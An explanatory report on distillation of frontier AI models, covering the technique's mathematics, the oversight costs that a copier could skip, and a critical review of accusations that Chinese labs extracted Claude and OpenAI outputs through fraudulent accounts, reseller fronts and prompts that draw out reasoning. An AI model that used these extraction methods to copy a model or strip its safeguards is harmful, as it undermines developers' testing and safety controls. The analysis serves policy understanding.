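# Distillation of frontier AI models by foreign competitors, and who pays for oversight

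## What is distillation, and what oversight could a copied model skip?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to shrink models, because large models are slow and expensive to run, and a small model that imitates a large one often does better than one trained only on the original data. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, traces the technique to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 used a large teacher to generate synthetic data and trained smaller classifiers on it.

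Developers routinely distil their own models. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gave the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers a fast and cheap option. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She said academics also often distil commercial models for research, which the field largely accepts as long as they do not build a commercial rival.

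A developer can train a student on a teacher it doesn't own by buying the teacher's answers, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider it a breach of their terms of use to train a competing model on their outputs. Distillation that breaks the teacher's terms is called unauthorised distillation. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of Chinese papers and documents, reports that Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique and notes that distillation is not illegal.

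The dispute concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. The oversight cost is the money, computing power and time that their developers spend on supervising, testing and safeguarding them, separate from what they spend on making them more capable. How much of this cost the developer of a student model could skip depends on what the student can learn from the teacher model's outputs, which depends on how distillation works.

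### Soft labels and temperature

The standard form of distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. They worked with classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of several classes. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. They pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong classes also contain information. Given a picture of a BMW, a network may assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but one still many times larger than the probability it assigns to "carrot". The plain label "BMW" leaves out this information. They called the teacher's full set of probabilities soft targets.

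The difficulty is that a good classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the rest hardly affects training. The remedy is to divide the logits $z_i$ by a number $\tau$, the temperature, before converting them:

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary output, and higher values flatten it. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance ($10^{-6}$) of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance ($10^{-9}$) of being a 7. A temperature of 20 replaces each probability with its twentieth root and then rescales them to add up to one. Before the rescaling, the 2 has a weight of almost 1, the 3 about 0.50 and the 7 about 0.35. The student can now learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7.

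The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to $\tau = 1$ in use. Where the developer also knows the correct label $y$, a second term rewards the student for predicting it. In the modern notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with $p$ for the teacher and $q_\theta$ for the student, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(\tau)} \,\|\, q_\theta^{(\tau)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\big[-\log q_\theta^{(1)}(y)\big]$$

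KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and equals zero only when they match. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between imitating the teacher and predicting the label. Typical values are 0.5 to 0.9 for $\alpha$ and 2 to 20 for the temperature. The gradients of the imitation term shrink as $1/\tau^2$, so the factor $\tau^2$ keeps a change in temperature from also changing the balance between the two terms.

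Hinton and his co-authors tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one that learned from the labels alone made 146. The same small network made 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned to treat 3s as far too unlikely. After they raised a single parameter, the small network's bias towards 3s, it identified 98.6% of the threes. They chose the size of the increase to give the best result on the test set, which inflates the figure. Even so, the small network had evidently learned a good deal about what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

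### What a text-only interface allows

A language model can be treated as a classifier that repeatedly chooses the next token (a word or part of a word), so a developer can apply the same loss at every position in a text. This requires the teacher's probabilities for each next token and, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes, a tokenizer that teacher and student share. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, provides both the probabilities and the tokenizer, while a proprietary model's paid interface usually returns only text.

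The student's developer then works as follows. It picks a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and collects the answers. It takes a base model, one already trained on general text, and continues the training on the collected pairs. Write $D$ for the distribution of prompts that the developer has chosen, $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the student's probability of the same answer. The training minimises the expected negative log-likelihood of the teacher's answers:

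$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum over tokens and the procedure is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same step as reducing the soft target at each position to a single observed token.

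This objective is closely related to the KL divergence. For any one answer,

$$-\log q_\theta(y \mid x) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q_\theta(y \mid x)} - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Averaging over the teacher's answers turns the first part into a KL divergence and the second into the teacher's entropy $H$, a measure of how varied its answers are. Averaging over the prompts then gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

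The last term does not contain $\theta$, so training cannot change it and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) drops it. Fine-tuning on sampled text therefore has the same goal as matching the teacher's full probabilities at a temperature of 1.

The text-only developer gets less information per query. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A developer who can read the probabilities learns all three at once, while one who receives only text sees one word and would have to ask many times to estimate the probabilities. The identity also assumes that the answers are random samples. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), which introduced training on whole teacher-written sequences for machine translation, instead used a search procedure to collect the teacher's most probable translations, and the identity no longer holds exactly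 for such data.

A prompt that the developer never sends has no weight under $D$, so the loss stays the same whatever the student does with it, including whether it refuses. The student's behaviour on such prompts comes from its base model and from whatever happens to generalise from training. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight students on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts from a collection of real chats. With GPT-4o as the scorer, a Qwen student of 14 billion parameters rose from 50.0 to 50.6 on unseen prompts from the same collection and fell from 49.1 to 48.2 on a different set of instructions. These changes are small, and two Llama students in the same experiment improved on all four test sets. Skill can therefore spread beyond the chosen prompts, but the objective does not guarantee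 it.

Imitation also trains the student on the phrasing of the teacher's text along with the decisions in it. Chi and colleagues found that the fine-tuned student reproduced more of the teacher's word sequences than a student trained by their own method, described below, but scored lower.

A buyer can ask a model for its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, as well as the answer itself. If each training example contains a trace $r$ followed by an answer $a$, the loss splits into $-\log q_\theta(r \mid x) - \log q_\theta(a \mid x, r)$, and the student receives a target for every intermediate step as well as for the answer. Sellers often withhold the original traces, but a prompt may still get a model to write out steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude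 to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down. Text produced that way may not match whatever led Claude to the answer, but it can still serve as training data if the steps are sound. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), a later Anthropic report alleges that a fixed instruction in every request drew out Claude's reasoning, which was then used to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen models.

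The teacher can also act as a grader. Here the student writes the answers, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. With $s(x, y)$ for the teacher's score, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s(x, y)\big]$$

The answers now come from the student, so the KL identity above does not apply. The student moves towards whatever the teacher rates highly, which may differ from what the teacher would have written. This method is attractive because the student practises recovering from its own mistakes, which it never does when it trains only on the teacher's text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) borrows a result from imitation learning theory that errors can grow with the square of an answer's length when the learner only copies, and in proportion to the length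 when it gets corrections on its own attempts. The book presents this as an analogy, since the theorem's assumptions do not fit language models cleanly.

Anthropic says it found grading tasks of this type in DeepSeek's traffic. But a developer can get a similar signal from a stock of teacher answers, without sending any grading requests. In the method of Chi and colleagues, a second model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and its score becomes the student's reward.

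None of these routes gives a developer the teacher model itself, whose parameters probably fill a file of several terabytes. Toner stressed that a developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation. Distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some phases of building its own model.

### The oversight that a frontier developer pays for

A base model continues text. It needs further training to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests, and much of that training relies on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The textbook puts the price of one judgement at a dollar or more from a person, sometimes above ten dollars, and at less than a cent from a strong AI model. At those prices, 100,000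 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model.

The textbook's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's judgements are consistent but biased, and models trained on them pick up those biases. A student model graded by a rival's model would therefore take on the rival model's biases. The saving from AI feedback doesn't depend on breaking anyone's terms, because a developer that grades with its own model also pays the low price.

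Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses such feedback. People write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises its own answers using principles from the list, and the developer fine-tunes it on the revised answers. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and these judgements replace human comparisons. Rubrics extend this approach to tasks without a single right answer. For a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, a rubric might require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, and a grading model checks each point separately. These methods are part of scalable oversight, the effort to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided.

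Other spending goes on finding out what a model can do. In red-teaming, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Some developers also write a safety case, which sets out why they think their precautions are sufficient. Toner described the many judgement calls this involves about how to test, which results to accept and how to deal with uncertainty.

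Once the model is on sale, the developer screens requests and answers with classifiers, verifies accounts and monitors use. According to Toner, the leading US companies use several layers of these controls, with mixed success, and tighter controls are likely to flag legitimate customers as well. Anthropic also uses classifiers and account checks to detect distillation.

All this spending buys three kinds of thing, and they fare very differently when someone copies the model.

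Trained-in behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, is produced by the model's weights. Developers create it through feedback training and the corrections they make after red-teaming. It is the only one of the three kinds that can show in the outputs, because every answer from the teacher is a sample of it. A student can therefore pick up some of it if its developer's prompts bring it out and the developer keeps those answers in the training data.

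Deployment safeguards, such as classifiers, account checks and monitoring, are separate from the model's weights, so distillation doesn't copy them. When a classifier blocks a request, the copier gets only an error or a stock notice, and training on those would not produce a working classifier. The student's developer has to build its own or go without. If it then releases the student's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without any safeguards the developer has added to its own service.

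A developer learns from testing its model which dangerous tasks the model can help with, where it fails, and why a release seemed acceptable. A competitor that trains a copy on the model's answers does not get these findings. Publishing them would help the competitor only in part, because they describe the teacher. The student has a different base model and training history, so its developer would need to test it separately, though published test methods would make that cheaper.

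Anthropic writes that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". This is necessarily true of deployment safeguards until the student's developer builds its own. For trained-in behaviour it is an empirical claim, and the company's announcement includes no measurements to support it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has made a similar claim about political neutrality, warning that copying can strip away guardrails that keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Political neutrality and the refusal of weapons requests are both at least partly trained-in, but one could survive distillation without the other.

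A company that distils its own model does not face the same gap. Google can put the filters that protect a large Gemini model around the Flash version too, and its testers already know where to look for problems. An outside developer using the same procedure starts without those filters or that knowledge, though it can still pay for its own testing and safeguards.

A national oversight requirement therefore raises the question of foreign copying. Suppose a government requires every developer under its jurisdiction to test for dangerous capabilities and monitor use. The teacher's developer bears the expense and delay, while a developer abroad can buy the teacher's answers, train on them and release a rival model without the same duties. The rule might then weaken the firms that comply, while some of the capability it was meant to govern appears elsewhere. The strength of this objection depends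 on the duty. Toner told the senators that worries about intellectual property must not become an excuse for keeping the government and the public uninformed. She thinks companies could disclose most of what matters, such as test results and safety cases, in an appropriate form without harming their competitiveness. A duty that delays a release for months is harder to defend in this way, because a competitor abroad can use the time.

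## What evidence is there that rival labs trained on leading models' outputs?

A foreign competitor can save on oversight by copying only if it trains on the leading models' outputs. To prove that a particular company did this, an accuser has to show that the company collected a leading model's answers and then trained a model on them. The leading model's seller is well placed to show the collection because it sees the requests, accounts and payments. It cannot see a rival's training data, so it usually has to infer the training from the kind of answers the rival asked for.

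The two most detailed accusations appeared within days of each other in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of misuse of its Claude models. The table lists both alongside the other main claims. Its last row is a Reuters document review, which makes no accusation but draws on what Chinese researchers wrote about their own work.

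| Accuser | Accused | Date | Volume claimed | Kind of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with Microsoft | DeepSeek | January 2025 | No figure | Suspicious account activity |
| OpenAI | DeepSeek and others | 12 February 2026 | No figure reported | Internal review linking accounts to DeepSeek staff |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 23 February 2026 | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | IP addresses, request metadata, traffic patterns |
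| Anthropic, in a letter | Alibaba | 10 June 2026 | 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts | Its own traffic counts |
| White House science adviser | Moonshot | July 2026 | "Large-scale" | Official statement |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | 8 September 2026 | "Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" | Lists of the US models used, without underlying data |
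| Anthropic | Seven labs in China | 10 September 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone | Traffic counts and descriptions of training pipelines |
| Reuters document review | No accusation | 17 November 2026 | Over 300 documents | Published papers, patents and official records |

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI soon began raising concerns in private. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, says both companies claimed that DeepSeek partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. But Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*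 says OpenAI claimed only that DeepSeek may have used its data. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI also said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it investigated.

Politicians soon stated the charge with more confidence. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" for it. In April 2025 the House committee on competition with China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation of OpenAI models to create R1. A year later Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told the same committee that independent reporting had corroborated this finding. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a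 think tank, cites a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's investigation and a Fortune story about Sacks's remark. Judging by their headlines, both stories report what the accusers said, so they do not corroborate the finding.

Mahmood also points out that V3, the base model for R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT, which outsiders could check. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers might well do this. But the web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote, and a model trained on web pages can pick up the same habit without its developer sending OpenAI a request. The mistake shows that ChatGPT's text reached V3, but not by which route.

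DeepSeek told the referees of its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model, V3, had trained on web text, which includes answers written by other AI systems. According to the paper, DeepSeek first produced a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3 on problems with checkable answers, with no worked examples to imitate. For R1 itself, it began with a few thousand examples of written-out reasoning. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek said it got some of these by prompting unnamed models to write detailed answers.

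Mahmood cites the DeepSeek paper for his estimate that the company probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. The number of samples fits DeepSeek's description, but the few accounts appear to be his inference. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the paper's referees, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other groups' replications suggested that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. No published evidence shows that the original R1 needed OpenAI's outputs, though nobody can rule out that it used some.

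In a February 2026 memo to the House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models while training the next generation of R1. An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries that masked their source, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI also reported behaviour consistent with unauthorised distillation from several other large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and some activity from Russia. According to Mahmood, the memo describes rivals using OpenAI's models to write answers, filter training data and stand in for human feedback.

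This charge is more specific than the one in 2025 because it ties the accounts to people at a named company. But it relies on an internal review that OpenAI described cautiously, and neither Bloomberg nor Mahmood reports a count of requests from the memo. The charge also can't establish what DeepSeek did before January 2025. In the same month, Google reported an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

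### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic quantified its accusations in February 2026, attributing over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. By its count, MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was behind each campaign. It based this on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. This is good evidence that people at those companies used Claude. The requests suggest they did so to develop models, since few other customers want Claude to grade answers against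 a rubric or to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. But 150,000 exchanges is modest, and a research group could produce that many in experiments that never reached a product.

The MiniMax case is the strongest of the three. Anthropic noticed the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to better models, but seldom so many at once.

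Outsiders cannot check these findings, because Anthropic's announcement contains only counts, descriptions and one example prompt, which the company says approximates those it saw. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it used the announcement to argue that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The counts may still be right, but these are reasons to want someone outside the company to examine the logs.

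In June, in a letter to US senators and White House officials, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*). According to Music Business Worldwide, Anthropic wrote that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, and asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs responsible for distillation and to help US labs share information about it. Alibaba had no comment.

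By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba had grown to over 151 million exchanges, covering May to July. Adding this to the earlier figure would count some exchanges twice, since both include May and the first days of June. The September report gives a volume for five companies, each over its own period. The daily averages below divide each volume by the number of days in its period, assumed to be the full 92 days for Alibaba and Moonshot.

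| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

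By these figures, DeepSeek sent about half as many requests as Moonshot in total but more than three times as many per day. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the two weeks in July were typical or unusually busy. DeepSeek's count is about 80 times what Anthropic reported for it in February, though some of that increase may reflect better detection.

An exchange with Claude does not always become a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as coming from their own models. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, so others may have served only to answer customers. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used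 Claude to help build the systems in which it trains its models. All of this may breach Anthropic's terms, but a count of 151 million exchanges does not mean that Qwen's training data contains 151 million examples from Claude.

The counts could also be too low. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Such purchases do not show up as requests from the buyer. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of using a shell company to run a reseller of American models in order to harvest the conversations. As evidence of this purpose, it points out that the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. That is suggestive, but a reseller that only wanted to make money from customers who can't buy Claude directly might make the same choice.

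Anthropic now makes stronger claims about training than it did in February. It alleges that Alibaba used reasoning extracted from Claude to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it could know this. SenseTime, by contrast, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor its training runs, so Anthropic could presumably read the relevant code in its own records. Anthropic's claims about training deserve more weight where a company used Claude as a programmer in this way than where Anthropic had only the prompts to go on.

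The companies have not rebutted Anthropic's account of the traffic in detail, though their silence is not an admission. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests for comment sent outside normal business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

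### Testing the US agencies' advisory

In April 2026 the White House published a memo in which Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, to distill frontier models. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of targeting Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model on general sale, according to Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The US claimed that Moonshot had built Fable's outputs into Kimi K3. A day after Chow's report, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence and that some had stressed K3's technical innovations. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting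 US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

The joint advisory of 8 September was the government's most detailed statement. For each of six companies, the agencies listed US models they said the company had distilled and the skills it had wanted from them. They published no requests, account records or training files to support the lists. Agencies often withhold such material to protect their sources, so they may still have it. But anyone can check the model names and dates in the lists against the public record.

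The DeepSeek list has the most serious problem, because most of the models on it came out after the DeepSeek models they allegedly helped train. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The earliest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in late February 2025, and the two Gemini 2.5 previews followed in the spring. Grok 4 came out in July, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI never used. If "GPT-4 Mini" means GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, then GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only three of the twelve that existed when R1 appeared.

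Later versions of the two DeepSeek models explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 at the end of May (FDD dates the R1 update to June). The new R1 could have learned from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and shortly after its release some developers claimed that DeepSeek had copied from Gemini. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out too late even for that version. They could have contributed only to later V3 models, such as V3.2, whose final version came out in December 2025, and in that case the campaign did not end in mid-2025.

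The agencies may have named the right models but the wrong dates, or they may have compressed a longer campaign into one sentence. They give no version numbers that would settle which. Either way, most of the list cannot apply to the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, which they describe as "released in early 2025". The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they do not estimate that cost.

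The MiniMax entry has a milder version of the same problem. The agencies accuse the company of distilling Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, in late 2025 to improve its M2 model. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can be true only of an update such as M2.1, which followed in December. The dates in the StepFun entry are more consistent, since the latest model listed, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, within the stated period of late 2025 to early 2026.

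The Moonshot list raises a different doubt because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Developers can distil it by training on its outputs without an OpenAI account or a way around any access restrictions, so the practice isn't unauthorised in the sense that matters here. The list also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that would be a strange choice of teacher model for a company trying to catch up with the best models of 2025. The agencies may have listed every American model that turned up in Moonshot's work, whether or not the company had improperly extracted anything from it.

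The claim about Fable 5 is the most important on the Moonshot list and the hardest to assess. Anthropic published the model's system card, its technical safety report, on 9 June 2026, and Kratsios made his accusation by 22 July. Moonshot therefore had about six weeks at most to collect Fable's answers and train Kimi K3 on them. That is a short time, but enough for a company that already had the software in place to do a late round of fine-tuning.

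Anthropic's own report fits poorly with the claim. Two days after the advisory, the company wrote that only one of its distillation cases had involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. In the attempt on Fable that it describes, Zhipu gave up because the model's safeguards made the results worse. Its account of Moonshot is mainly about the Opus models. The two documents don't strictly conflict, since Anthropic presented selected cases and the agencies may have learned something from other sources. Still, Anthropic runs Fable, had counted 23 million exchanges from Moonshot, and had strong reason to report that its best model had helped to train a prominent competitor.

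The agencies also wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement", citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale alone can't support that claim, because a large number of requests might still have contributed only a small part of what a model learned. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, while a US official said Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed.

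The agencies also wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a much weaker charge than direction or funding, and "likely" weakens it further. If the agencies used the word in the standard sense of US intelligence analysts, it means a probability of roughly 55 to 80%. They did not specify which officials knew, what they knew or when.

Chinese officials almost certainly knew of the distillation allegations, since OpenAI's suspicions had been public since January 2025. US Commerce Department officials also raised the issue with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. However, the agencies published no evidence that Chinese officials knew of particular campaigns while they were under way. The government documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction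 to distil American models. For example, eight Chinese agencies supported distillation for industrial uses in a policy package in January 2026.

### What Chinese researchers wrote about their own work

Reuters reviewed over 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. A rival's training is hard for outsiders to see, but some of the people who did the training had described it in these documents. The Reuters report, which the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times carried, gives three examples from the papers.

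In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs elsewhere.

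Alibaba's own researchers published the second example in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers and trained smaller Qwen models on them. The third, from February 2026, is joint work by Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan. The researchers had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. None of the three institutions responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

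The Alibaba paper is the clearest evidence that one of the accused companies trained on a leading American model's outputs, because the company's own staff wrote it. It is weaker evidence for the charge of industrial-scale extraction, since the researchers worked on smaller models, used OpenAI's systems rather than Claude, and published a year before the traffic that Anthropic counted. The Shanghai project used about 5,000 answers, while Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months. Reuters found signs that the practice has spread beyond research, with Chinese companies developing software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the training material. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice is attractive because a team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and reuse it in training its own model.

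A paper of this kind does not necessarily describe a breach of terms, because OpenAI's restriction on using its output to develop competing models has exceptions, and much depends on who did the work and what they did with the result. The Reuters evidence is therefore strong that distillation happened but weaker on whether it was unauthorised. Anthropic has strong evidence that the companies broke its access rules, and weaker evidence of what they did with the answers.

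### Beijing's denial and counter-accusation

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory on 9 September. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusation baseless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use and that benefits developing countries in particular, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect the commercial interests of a few companies. The ministry did not discuss any particular company, model or count, so its denial does not rebut Anthropic's traffic figures or the agencies' lists.

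Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. A US official said Chinese officials were more flexible in the Chengdu talks, where they said they were open to acting if distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment.

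The ministry's main counter-accusation is that American companies distil Chinese models extensively and admit it in their own reports. The claim has some support. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 among other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But Moonshot publishes the weights of K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models under terms that restrict training competitors. The American complaint is largely about breaking those terms and using false accounts, and the Inkling case involves neither.

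xAI would have been a better example for the ministry to use. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's proprietary models, according to Engadget. Both companies are American, and the agencies say Chinese companies have distilled xAI's own Grok models. Musk's admission doesn't make the accusations against the Chinese companies any less likely to be true, but it does make it harder to present the practice as peculiar to China.

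The ministry also objected to the terms themselves, especially the "broad geographical restrictions" in some American companies' user agreements. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, for national security reasons, so a programmer in China who uses Claude for ordinary work through a reseller already breaks its rules. Evidence that requests came from China through disguised accounts is therefore not enough to show distillation, and Anthropic also has to rely on the content and pattern of the requests.

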